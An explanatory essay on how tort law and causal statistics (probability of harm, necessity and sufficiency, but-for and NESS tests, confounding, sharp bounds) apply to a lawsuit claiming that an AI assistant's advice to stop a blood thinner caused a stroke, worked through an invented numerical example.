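# Probability of harm as a test of whether one AI output caused an injury, and what population data can prove about it

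## What must be shown to blame one AI output for one injury?

Under tort law, a part of civil law, an injured person can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. When the alleged cause is something an AI system wrote, the claimant has to connect one output to one injury, but often the only available figures describe other people who received similar outputs. Statisticians call one relevant quantity the probability of harm, which is roughly the chance that a person would suffer the injury if exposed but not otherwise. Whether population figures can settle anything about one claimant depends heavily on why some people received the output and others did not, and usually nobody has measured that.

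In an invented example, 100,000 patients take a blood-thinning medicine to keep clots from forming and reaching the brain. An AI assistant gives 10,000 of them a schedule for stopping the medicine, and the other 90,000 don't receive it. X=1 means a patient received the schedule, and Y=1 means a patient had a stroke within 90 days.

| | Stroke (Y=1) | No stroke (Y=0) | Total | Stroke rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
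| Received the schedule (X=1) | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Did not receive it (X=0) | 900 | 89,100 | 90,000 | 1% |

One of the 300 sues the company that runs the assistant, alleging that the schedule cut the dose too fast. This case is simpler than real suits over chatbot outputs because the chat log proves that the claimant received the schedule, the hospital file proves the stroke, and the counts are exact. Nobody has recorded why any patient did or did not receive the schedule.

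### Where causation sits in the claim

Under California's standard jury instruction for negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. For negligence over a product, the council's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) also requires proof that the defendant designed, made or supplied the product and was negligent in doing so. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation, which Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a teaching module for law students, treat as a requirement of every tort case.

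The "substantial factor" test is stricter than it sounds. Under *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is a substantial factor if reasonable people would see it as having helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional sentence in the instruction also rules out conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. This is the but-for test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes as by far the dominant test of factual cause in both tort and criminal law. Courts also apply a separate requirement, "proximate cause", to decide whether a defendant who did cause a harm should be held liable for it. The company might argue here that the patient freely chose to follow the schedule, which matters in court but can't be resolved with stroke statistics.

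Before anyone can apply the but-for test, someone has to specify the act and the harm, as Gold and colleagues point out. Neither is obvious in the stroke case. The act in a negligence claim is the careless conduct, so the natural comparison is between the schedule the patient got and what a careful assistant would have written, perhaps a slower schedule or advice to ring the prescribing doctor. The lower row of the table is a poor substitute for that careful answer, since most of those 90,000 patients presumably never asked the assistant anything. The definition of the harm also has to account for timing. If a patient would have had the same stroke on day 120 without the schedule, a 90-day count treats that patient as someone who would have avoided it. Gold and colleagues discuss a person who gets cancer at 35 because of a carcinogen and would otherwise have got it at 40. The carcinogen caused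 an earlier cancer, and a court would have to take those five years into account when it set the damages.

In American civil cases, the claimant usually has to prove all of this by a preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines for juries as "more probably true than not true". Under New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998), the party with the burden of proof, here the claimant, fails if the evidence is equally balanced. The stroke patient must therefore show a better than even chance that the stroke would not have happened without the schedule.

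### Can it cause strokes, and did it cause this one?

In most accident cases, nobody needs statistics to show what caused the injury. Gold and colleagues contrast a car passenger's broken arm right after a crash with lung cancer that the same passenger develops years later. The arm was sound before the crash, and the crash is the only plausible cause of the break. Lung cancer has several possible causes, including smoking, radon and asbestos, and takes decades to appear. A stroke in a patient on blood thinners falls between the two. The delay is short, but there are many competing causes, and the patient was taking the medicine because a doctor already feared a clot.

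For injuries of this sort, courts divide the causal question in two. General causation is whether the exposure can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's injury. Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025) use the same division in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that American judges consult. *Causality and Association* (2007) draws a version from the Australian case *Seltsam* in which the claimant must prove each part separately to the standard of "more probably than not".

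*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes litigation in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court held that the women had not shown that daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg can cause diabetes (general causation). It left the question open for 80 mg. In the two test cases, the plaintiffs also failed to show that Lipitor had caused their own diabetes (specific causation).

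Showing that something can cause an injury rarely shows that it caused a particular one. DES, a synthetic estrogen, was an exception. In the 1960s a vaginal cancer previously known only in middle-aged and older women appeared in teenagers and women in their early twenties, and researchers traced it to DES their mothers had taken in pregnancy. Gold and colleagues note that the cancer had no competing cause in women that young, so showing that the drug could cause it also showed that the drug had caused their cases. Smoking is more typical. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers, but even a ratio that high did not identify which smokers got cancer because they smoked.

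General causation is probably easier for the stroke claimant to prove. Stopping a blood thinner removes protection against clots, so it is clear without population data that some patients will have strokes as a result. Strictly, though, the exposure here is receiving a text, which does nothing to a patient who ignores it, so even general causation depends partly on how many people follow what the assistant writes. Specific causation is harder to prove, and it is a different kind of question from those medical studies answer. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) distinguishes the effects of causes, which most scientific work investigates, from the causes of effects, which matter most to courts.

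Dawid and Musio sort questions about individuals into four kinds, and the stroke table shows how differently they behave:

- **Forecasting.** A patient has just received the schedule. How likely is a stroke? If the patient resembles the others who received it, 3%.
- **Backcasting.** A patient has had a stroke. Did the patient receive the schedule? Of the 1,200 stroke patients 300 did, so the chance is 25%.
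- **Decision.** Should a patient ask for the schedule? Here one needs the risk for the same sort of patient with it and without it, and the two rows of the table may hold different sorts of patient.
- **Attribution.** This patient received the schedule and had a stroke. Was it because of the schedule?

In an attribution question, both events are already known. Everyone agrees that the patient received the schedule and had the stroke. They dispute whether the schedule caused the stroke, and defining that relation requires some extra notation.

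### Four types of patient

Each person has two potential outcomes. Y1 is what would happen to the person with the exposure, and Y0 is what would happen without it. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) traces this notation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) illustrates potential outcomes with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it. Hera receives one and lives, and would have lived anyway. The transplant had an effect only on Zeus, because only his two potential outcomes differ.

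With an injury that either happens or does not, there are only four possible pairs. Hernán and Robins have a one-word name for each.

| Type | With the schedule (Y1) | Without it (Y0) | Name in Hernán and Robins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured either way | 1 | 1 | Doomed |
| Injured only if exposed | 1 | 0 | Hurt |
| Injured only if not exposed | 0 | 1 | Helped |
| Never injured | 0 | 0 | Immune |

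All four are medically believable. Some patients have a badly diseased artery and will have a stroke whatever they do about the medicine. Others would have stayed on the medicine and been fine, but follow the schedule and form a clot. Some could be injured only if they were not exposed to the schedule, because blood thinners can cause bleeding, including in the brain, and because some people would otherwise have stopped the medicine overnight. Most patients have no stroke in either case.

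The claimant received the schedule and had a stroke, so Y1=1. This rules out the helped and the immune, so the claimant either would have had the stroke anyway or had it only because of the schedule. Under the but-for test, the claimant wins on causation only in the second case. The two cases differ only in Y0, the outcome without the schedule, which nobody observed because the claimant received the schedule.

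Better records do not fix this. A brain scan or a full medical history may make one type look more likely than the other, and lawyers will argue over such evidence, but it can only support an inference about Y0, which no one observed. Hernán and Robins describe this as a missing-data problem, because an individual effect compares two outcomes and one of them is always missing. One can sometimes try both conditions in turn on the same person for a passing complaint such as a headache, but not for a stroke.

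A perfect experiment on other people would not show what caused one person's injury either. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The trial would give these same results whether the drug has no effect on anyone or saves 10% of the population and kills a different 10%.

The stroke table has the same ambiguity. Suppose the 10,000 patients who received the schedule would otherwise have had strokes at the same 1% rate as everyone else, or 100 strokes in all. Perhaps 100 patients would have had strokes with or without the schedule, and another 200 had strokes only because they received it. Or perhaps the schedule caused all 300 strokes and prevented strokes in 100 other patients. Both possibilities give 300 strokes with the schedule and 100 without it, but a third of the 300 stroke patients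 have no but-for claim in the first case, while all of them have one in the second.

Critics of the potential-outcomes model usually object that it treats Y1 and Y0 as facts about a person, fixed before anything happens, even though a stroke may be partly a matter of luck. Greenland and Robins answer that the model can use two risks instead of two fixed outcomes, and that critics attacked it without evidence that it had misled anyone in a real example. A more practical restriction is that the notation assumes one patient's outcome does not depend on who else received the schedule. A patient who forwards the schedule to a friend on the same medicine breaks that assumption.

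### Why the two groups may differ

Those mixtures rest on the assumption that the 10,000 would have had strokes at a rate of 1% without the schedule. There is little reason to believe this, because people who ask an assistant how to stop a medicine may already have decided to stop, perhaps after a frightening nosebleed or because they could no longer afford the prescription. Many would have stopped without the schedule, either on advice from a forum or by just not taking the pills, and their stroke risk would have risen anyway.

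This is confounding, which Greenland and Robins define as a difference in baseline risk. The unexposed group is used to estimate what would have happened to the exposed group without the exposure, but the two groups' risks would have differed anyway. Dawid and Musio describe almost the same situation for medicines, where wanting a treatment can be associated with poorer health, so the effect of wanting it is mixed with the effect of taking it.

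The error could range from trivial to decisive. If 3% of the 10,000 would have had strokes without the schedule, the schedule added nothing to the total. If 5% would have, there would have been 500 strokes, and the schedule prevented 200 on balance. Even then, some of the 300 might have been injured only because of the schedule, if it hurt some patients and protected more. The comparison with the other patients can also make the schedule look less harmful than it was. Suppose that many of those who asked had doctors who considered them low-risk and had told them they could come off the medicine soon. Without the schedule, the 10,000 might then have had strokes at a rate of only 0.2%, or 20 strokes.

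Analysts can correct for measured differences between patients, such as age, heart rhythm and history of strokes, by comparing patients who are alike in those respects. For a doctor choosing between treatments, Dawid and Musio's condition for this correction is that analysts know how the doctor chose and have data on the patient characteristics the doctor used. The invented records meet neither part of the condition. Pharmacy files don't record a patient's intention to stop taking a drug. The chat log may well record it ("I've decided to come off these"), but patients who never opened a chat have no log, so analysts can't match the patients who asked with patients who had the same intention and didn't ask.

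The standard solution is to assign the exposure at random, so that the two groups differ in intentions and illnesses only by chance. Researchers cannot ethically do that with something they suspect of causing harm. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that studies of harmful exposures in people are therefore observational, except for trials of medicines whose likely benefits outweigh their risks. A trial that sent a suspect stopping schedule to randomly chosen heart patients would not qualify, so anyone investigating the 300 strokes would have to rely on records of who happened to ask.

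## How does the probability of harm differ from the but-for test?

Two assumptions together fix every number in the stroke example. The first is that the reasons some patients received the schedule had no bearing on their stroke risk, so without it the 10,000 would have had strokes at the same 1% rate as everyone else. The second is that the schedule never prevented a stroke, which statisticians call monotonicity. Neither assumption is realistic, but under both, any gap that remains between the probability of harm and the but-for test comes from the definitions, not from missing data.

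### The same patients, counted three ways

*Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) defines the probability of harm as the share of a population who would suffer the injury if and only if they were exposed. Hernán and Robins call these people "hurt". The schedule raised the stroke rate from 1% to 3% and protected nobody, so 2,000 of the 100,000 patients, or 2%, were hurt.

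Most of those 2,000 never had a stroke. Under the two assumptions, patients whom the schedule would hurt are equally common among those who received it and those who didn't. About 200 of the 2,000 received it and had a stroke because of it. The other 1,800 didn't receive it and stayed well, and no one can identify them.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) assign a separate probability to each of these two sets of patients, using definitions Pearl published in 1999. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who was exposed and injured would not have been injured without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who was neither exposed nor injured would have been injured if exposed.

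| Quantity | Definition | In the stroke example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | P(Y1=1, Y0=0) | 2,000 of all 100,000 patients: 2% |
| Probability of necessity | P(Y0=0), given X=1 and Y=1 | 200 of the 300 with the schedule and a stroke: 67% |
| Probability of sufficiency | P(Y1=1), given X=0 and Y=0 | 1,800 of the 89,100 with neither: about 2% |

One identity links them:

probability of harm = P(X=1, Y=1) × probability of necessity + P(X=0, Y=0) × probability of sufficiency

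With the stroke figures, that is 0.003 × 0.67 + 0.891 × 0.0202, or 0.002 + 0.018, which gives 0.02. The identity holds with or without the two assumptions, because it only adds up the hurt people in two of the table's four cells. All the hurt must fall into those two cells, since a hurt person ends up injured with the exposure and well without it.

The probability of sufficiency matters to people who have not yet been exposed. Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr. B, who has survived a disease without a certain painkiller and wonders whether to start taking it. His risk is the chance that the drug would kill someone who has survived without it. The death rate among users can differ from this because users may be a different sort of patient, and the rate in a trial can differ because a trial includes people who would have died without the drug. A patient on blood thinners who is doing well and is considering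 asking the assistant for a schedule is in the same position.

### What a court already knows

The stroke claimant is past that stage, because nobody in court disputes that X=1 and Y=1. The claimant still has to meet the but-for test. Section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, defines factual cause by this test, as Gilboa (2019) notes in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*. In the notation, the claimant has to show that Y0=0. The probability of necessity is the chance that Y0=0, given that X=1 and Y=1. Here it is 67%, which meets the civil standard if a court will accept a figure for 300 people as a figure for one of them.

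The probability of harm is an average over all 100,000 patients, and 99,700 of them have no claim to bring. The company's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the schedule endangers only one patient in fifty, but that would be no defence. If strokes were a hundred times rarer in both groups, the probability of harm would fall to 0.02% and the probability of necessity would still be 67%. The probability of harm can also be high when the but-for test is not met. An exposure that raises the risk of some injury from 50% to 90% has a probability of harm of 40%, twenty times that of the schedule. But only 44% of the people who were exposed and injured would have avoided the injury without the exposure, so a claimant with no other evidence would lose.

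Tian and Pearl give an extreme example of the difference, an invented lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, and the manufacturer argues that the increase is too small to hold the drug responsible. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, against 28 of 1,000 non-users. If none of those 2,000 people had taken the drug, the trial's rate implies 28 deaths. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.2% and 1.6%, while the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial alone would have given a probability of necessity of 12.5%, which is the 2 excess deaths divided by the 16 deaths on the drug. The numbers are contrived, and real data will rarely fit together so neatly, but the example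 shows that the probability of harm can be tiny even when it is certain that a particular patient would have lived without the drug.

The 2% could still matter in the stroke case when the jury decides whether the company was careless. Gilboa describes the Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the injury it would avoid. The number of patients a schedule is likely to injure is relevant to that comparison, but it isn't evidence about who caused an injury that has already happened.

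### Compared with which answer?

So far X=0 has meant that a patient did not receive the schedule. A negligence court would want a narrower comparison. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, insist that the injury must be linked to the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a speeding train that reached a spot just as a tree fell there. The accident would not have happened without the journey, but the negligent part was the speeding. A train going even faster would also have missed the tree, so speeding as such was arguably not necessary for the collision.

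The claimant argues that the schedule was wrongful because it was too fast. The company's assistant could instead have refused, added a warning or written a slower schedule, and these alternatives would have had different effects on people already set on stopping. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example, and assume that the fast schedule protected no one who would have been harmed under the alternative in that row.

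| What happens instead | Strokes among the 10,000 | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The patient never consults the assistant | 100 | 67% |
| The assistant refuses, and some patients stop overnight | 240 | 20% |
| It gives the same schedule with a warning to ring the doctor first | 165 | 45% |
| It gives a slower schedule | 105 | 65% |

The claimant wins against two of these alternatives and loses against the other two, even though the patient, the stroke and the 300 cases are the same each time. Any row can serve as X=0 in the formula, which provides no basis for choosing between them.

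Legal practice narrows the choice somewhat. Wright and Puppe complain that a counterfactual question invites speculation, such as whether a driver who was ten miles over the limit would otherwise have been driving at some other speed or playing golf. They say the usual practical solution is to remove only the condition at issue and keep everything else the same. Here the patient would still consult the assistant and still want to stop, which rules out the top row, the one closest to the comparison in the raw stroke data.

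Each of the three remaining rows describes something that might be reasonable for an assistant to do. Gilboa calls this causal underdetermination, where the but-for test gives contradictory results because a careful defendant could have acted in more than one way. Courts tend to treat it as a failure to prove causation. In *Castro v. San Diego Gas & Electric*, a California appeals court cited a rule that if a defendant rebuts causation on one theory of negligence, it does not matter that another theory stands. For the strokes, that rule might let the company avoid liability by pointing to the warning alone, since 45% is not enough.

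One of Gilboa's remedies is to average the risks of the alternatives. If two careful courses were equally likely and would have left injury risks of 60% and 20%, the average risk is 40%, so the chance that carelessness made the difference is 60%. For the stroke claimant, averaging the warning and the slower schedule gives 55%, which is enough to win, but adding refusal to the list lowers it to 43%. The parties would therefore argue about which answers count as careful and how likely each was. That is probably the right dispute to have, since juries already have to decide what a careful defendant would have done, but no population study can supply the list of careful answers.

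### Two sufficient causes, and one that came too late

Even when the alternative is settled, the but-for test sometimes gives an answer that courts reject. Suppose the schedule tells a patient to halve the number of tablets, and in the same week a careless pharmacist fills the bottle with half-strength tablets. The patient has a stroke caused by a clot. Either mistake alone would have left too little medicine to stop the clot, so the stroke would have happened without the other. Under the but-for test, then, neither mistake caused the stroke.

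Lawyers' usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, each big enough to have done it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts uniformly hold both defendants liable when each one's wrongful act was sufficient. Wright and Puppe describe Friedrich Toepel as almost alone in defending the but-for result that neither fire was a cause.

Pre-emption is different because one cause produces the harm before another can. For example, a patient follows the schedule, stops the medicine on Monday and has a stroke on Thursday. On Tuesday a friend sends a forum post with equally bad advice, which would have persuaded the patient to stop if they hadn't already. Without the schedule, the stroke would still have happened, perhaps a day later. Most people would still say that the schedule caused the stroke and the post did not, and courts agree in cases where one fire burns down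 a house before another arrives.

One way to repair the but-for test is to describe the injury more exactly. The schedule was necessary for a stroke on that Thursday, even if it wasn't necessary for a stroke at some point. Wright and Puppe object that this method can make anything a necessary condition. If the description of the injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. They add that an earlier date doesn't always identify the real cause, because a cause can also delay a death. In a standard puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have been fatal.

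Wright's own test does not require the injury to depend on the conduct. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions for the injury. Halved tablets, a tendency to clot and the absence of any other protection were together sufficient for a stroke, and the halving was necessary to that set. A second set, with the weak tablets in place of the halved dose, was also sufficient, so the pharmacist's mistake is a cause too. The forum post is not a cause, because any sufficient set containing it would also need the patient to be still taking the medicine on Tuesday, and the patient was not.

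Wright's test is hard for a claimant with only statistics to meet, because it requires knowing which sets were complete, and the population table doesn't show how each stroke came about. A patient with a diseased artery who would have had the same stroke regardless has Y1=1 and Y0=1, as do the patient with the weak tablets and the patient with the forum post. All three are among the 100 strokes that the formula treats as bound to happen, although only the first stroke had nothing to do with the schedule. Where backup causes are common, then, 67% is a minimum for the share of the 300 strokes that the schedule caused in Wright's sense. They may well be common here, since many people who ask how to stop a medicine would have found some other way to stop it.

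American law has modified the but-for test in several ways. The first two Restatements used a test of whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls that test circular and vague, and suggests that it avoids a wrong answer about the two fires mostly because it is so vague. The third Restatement returned to but-for in section 26 and dealt with the two fires separately in section 27, under which each of several acts counts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. California kept "substantial factor". The but-for sentence in its jury instruction is optional, so a judge can leave it out when two sufficient causes were at work. Jurors then have only to decide whether the schedule contributed more than trivially, and no quantity in the formulas corresponds to that judgment.

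A company found to have caused an injury may still avoid liability. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit on responsibility when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway from a cause for which nobody is legally responsible. The limit might apply if the other cause was the friend's forum post, but not if it was the pharmacist's carelessness. The limit isn't uniform, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that defendants almost always remain liable when the second sufficient cause was natural, such as an avalanche.

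How the claimant describes the fault may also matter. According to the same entry, courts are much less willing to find liability for duplicated omissions than for duplicated acts. A claimant in the weak-tablets case would therefore do better to complain that the schedule was too fast than that a warning was missing, though both complaints concern the same text.

In the formula, the patient's decision to follow the schedule is part of how receiving the text leads to a stroke. In law, a later human act can break the chain between the defendant and the harm, but the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia are strict. The later actor must have acted voluntarily, with serious fault, usually intending the harm, and for reasons the defendant did not supply. A patient who trusts the schedule hardly meets these conditions, because the schedule supplied the reason, though someone who asked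 for it in order to bring on a stroke might meet them.

### Rival definitions of harm

Computer scientists have tried to define harm in a way that an AI system could use when choosing what to do, and they faced the same two difficulties, the choice of alternative and the backup cause. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a philosophical account on which an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and replaces "without it" with a stated default action. The harm of an act is then the expected amount by which the person would have done better under the default, given what actually happened. Cases where the person would have done worse under the default count as zero.

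If a stroke scores 0 and no stroke scores 1, this reproduces both quantities from the lawsuit. For a patient who received the schedule and had a stroke, the harm is the probability of necessity, the 67% chance that the default would have prevented the stroke. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected harm of giving the schedule is 3% × 67%, which is the 2% probability of harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients.

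They give no general rule for choosing the default, and regard this as a strength. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, the sensible default is that treatment. A passing bystander has no such duty, so the default is to do nothing, and a bystander who does nothing has failed to help but has not caused harm. This is close to how a negligence court reasons, and it does not change the four-row table.

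*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a level of wellbeing as the default. As Richens and colleagues restate the definition, an act harms someone if the result is worse than that default and the act, rather than some available alternative, actually caused that result instead of a better one. To test for actual causation, one may change the act while holding other facts as they really were. The schedule therefore counts as a cause of the stroke despite the forum post, because if the post still persuades nobody and the schedule is removed, the patient keeps taking the medicine and has no stroke.

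Richens and colleagues can reach the same result by counting only some of the paths from act to outcome, but the analyst has to decide which. Two of their own examples show that this decision can determine whether an act counts as harm. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a second thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. The equations are identical, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not, so Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented torture. Beckers and colleagues had objected that the theory has no rule for when to ignore a prevented event and when to count it. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study causal effects along particular paths must choose in the same way, which is fair but doesn't answer the objection.

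The freedom to hold facts fixed can also lead to counterintuitive results. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who lets a soldier drown in a river watched by two snipers. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue and the other will shoot if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, the officer's failure to swim out counts as a cause of the death. Most people would say he made no difference, and courts would probably agree, given their reluctance to treat duplicated omissions as causes.

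Another difference would matter more to the company. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which extends the definition to amounts of harm, compares an act with whichever available act would have turned out best for that person, according to Richens and colleagues. By that measure Treatment 1 is harmful after all, because in the model behind the example 16% of patients die under it who would have lived under Treatment 2. A stroke claimant could likewise point to any answer that would have prevented the stroke, even one that no careful assistant would have written. Negligence law is less demanding. For an ordinary claim with one cause and an agreed idea of a careful answer, the definition of Richens and colleagues fits negligence law more closely, but Beckers and colleagues treat backup causes better.

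### Should a death caused weigh more than a death not prevented?

There is a separate dispute, mostly among statisticians who study medical treatment, about whether to use such quantities to make decisions. Mueller and Pearl argue that we should, using the example of an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures for women are the same. When patients choose for themselves, the survival rate for men is 70% both among those who take the drug and among those who don't. For women, it is 27% among those who take it and 70% among those who don't. Combining both kinds of data, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, while it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They say that a man therefore has a decision to make that a woman does not, which the trial alone would not have shown. Doctors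 would also have a reason to look for what distinguishes the men the drug would kill, because male survival would rise to 70% if they could keep the drug from those men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, object to giving such harm extra weight in decisions. If the outcome is death, they write, more people will in general die under the policy that looks best on the counterfactual approach than under one based only on what experiments can show. In Mueller and Pearl's example, treating 100 men saves 49 and kills 21, a net gain of 28 lives. A health service that counted each death caused by the drug as equal to three deaths it failed to prevent would weigh 63 against 49 and withhold the drug, and 28 more of every 100 men would die. It would withhold the drug at any weight above about 2.3. Peña uses a weight of 1.5 in a different example, and at that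 weight the men would still get the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud also quote Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

Avoiding harm doesn't have to mean giving up that much benefit. Richens and colleagues fitted a model to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The 90% depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which researchers can't observe in any trial. Sarvet and Stensrud dislike the approach in large part because it relies on predictions of response types that nobody can measure.

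In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reject Mueller and Pearl's interpretation that their critics want to remove counterfactual reasoning from the subject. They offer a general proof that the two approaches always agree on what counts as harm, so in uncontroversial settings people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions. If so, the remaining disagreement is over how much causing a death should weigh against failing to prevent one, which is more a question of ethics than of statistics.

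The objection about extra deaths doesn't count against using the probability of necessity after the fact, because a court hearing the stroke claim isn't choosing a treatment policy. But the objection does apply to the incentives that liability gives the company. Suppose, without the two assumptions, that 500 of the 10,000 would have had strokes without the schedule, and that it prevented all 500 but caused 300 others. All 300 stroke patients could then satisfy the but-for test, and the company would save money by withdrawing an answer that had reduced strokes by 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a rule under which defendants are not liable for a harm if their act did not make it more probable, even if the harm would not have happened without the act. A court that applied this rule would protect the company but award the 300 nothing, although each of them would have escaped a stroke without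 the schedule.

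## What can population data say when the reasons for exposure are unknown?

The 2% probability of harm and the 67% probability of necessity both depend on two assumptions, no confounding and monotonicity. Without them, the stroke counts are compatible with almost any answer. Adding them back one at a time shows that one narrows the range of possible answers much more than the other.

### Eight unknowns and four counts

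Each cell of the stroke table could contain two of the four types of patient (doomed, hurt, helped and immune).

| What happened | Patients | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, stroke | 300 | Doomed or hurt |
| Schedule, no stroke | 9,700 | Helped or immune |
| No schedule, stroke | 900 | Doomed or helped |
| No schedule, no stroke | 89,100 | Hurt or immune |

That makes eight unknown numbers, two in each row, and the records give only the total of each pair. Tian and Pearl use linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest possible values of a quantity when the constraints are simple sums. Here, no group can have fewer than zero patients, and the two groups in each row must add up to that row's total. The method finds the permitted splits with the most and the fewest hurt patients.

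With so few constraints, one can do the search by hand. Hurt patients can only be in the top and bottom rows. There may be none at all, if the 300 were all doomed and the 89,100 all immune. At the other extreme, everyone in both rows was hurt, which makes 89,400 people. So:

0 ≤ probability of harm ≤ P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0) = 0.003 + 0.891 = 0.894

The probability of necessity depends only on how the 300 in the top row divide, and no other row restricts that division, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

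The table cannot rule out that the schedule could give strokes to nine patients in ten, because it has no information about what the schedule would have done to the 89,100 people who never received it and stayed well. Any doctor would reject that figure, but would do so using medical knowledge that the table does not contain. The upper limit is this high because few patients received the schedule. If 90% of patients had received it, with the same two stroke rates, the upper limit on the probability of harm would have been 12.6%. The probability of necessity would still have ranged from 0 to 1.

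These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is true of some possible population with exactly these records. Narrowing them requires a further assumption or a different kind of data. For harder versions of the problem, which also include trial results, Tian and Pearl took their formulas from a computer program written by Balke and published no proofs. Li and Pearl supplied the proofs in 2019, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

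More data of the same kind would not help either. Records on 100 million patients would give analysts more precise estimates of the four proportions, but each row would still mix two types. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018) explain this in Bayesian terms in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*. An analyst starts with a belief about how Y1 and Y0 are related in the same person, given the overall risk of each. New data will correct the two risks but won't change that belief, because nobody ever observes both outcomes in one person.

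Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that the bounds are the same whether each patient's outcomes are fixed in advance or remain random even for someone who knows everything about the patient. The trouble therefore doesn't come from treating outcomes as fixed, even though a stroke is partly bad luck.

### If the two groups were alike

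Now suppose there is no confounding, so that the 10,000 would have had strokes at the same 1% rate as the other patients. Without the schedule, 100 of them would have had a stroke. Nobody knows which 100, but at most 100 of the 300 stroke patients can be among them. The schedule therefore made the difference for at least 200 of the 300, or 67%. In general:

probability of necessity ≥ [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1 − 1/(risk ratio)

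The risk ratio here is 3%/1%, or 3, and 1 − 1/3 is 67%.

The upper limit stays at 100%, because the 100 patients who would have had strokes anyway could all be among the 9,700 who received the schedule and had none. It falls below 100% only when the two risks add up to more than 100%, because the uninjured group is then too small to include everyone who would have been injured anyway. With the exposure that raises a risk from 50% to 90%, 50 of every 100 exposed people would have been injured without it, but only ten are uninjured. At least 40 of the 90 injured would therefore have been injured anyway, which caps the probability of necessity at 56%. For injuries as rare as a stroke within 90 days, the uninjured group is always large enough, so the upper limit stays at 100% and rules nothing out.

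The range for the probability of harm narrows much more, from 0–89.4% to 2–3%. The probability is 2% if the schedule protected nobody and 3% if the schedule caused every stroke that occurred with it.

If the groups really are alike, rates for a rare injury can prove a claimant's case but can't disprove it, because only the lower limit moves. A risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above 50%, a threshold courts have often used. But Dawid and colleagues warn that a ratio below 2 does not put the probability below 50%. With a ratio of 1.5, the exposure caused at least a third of the injuries among exposed people, and possibly all of them.

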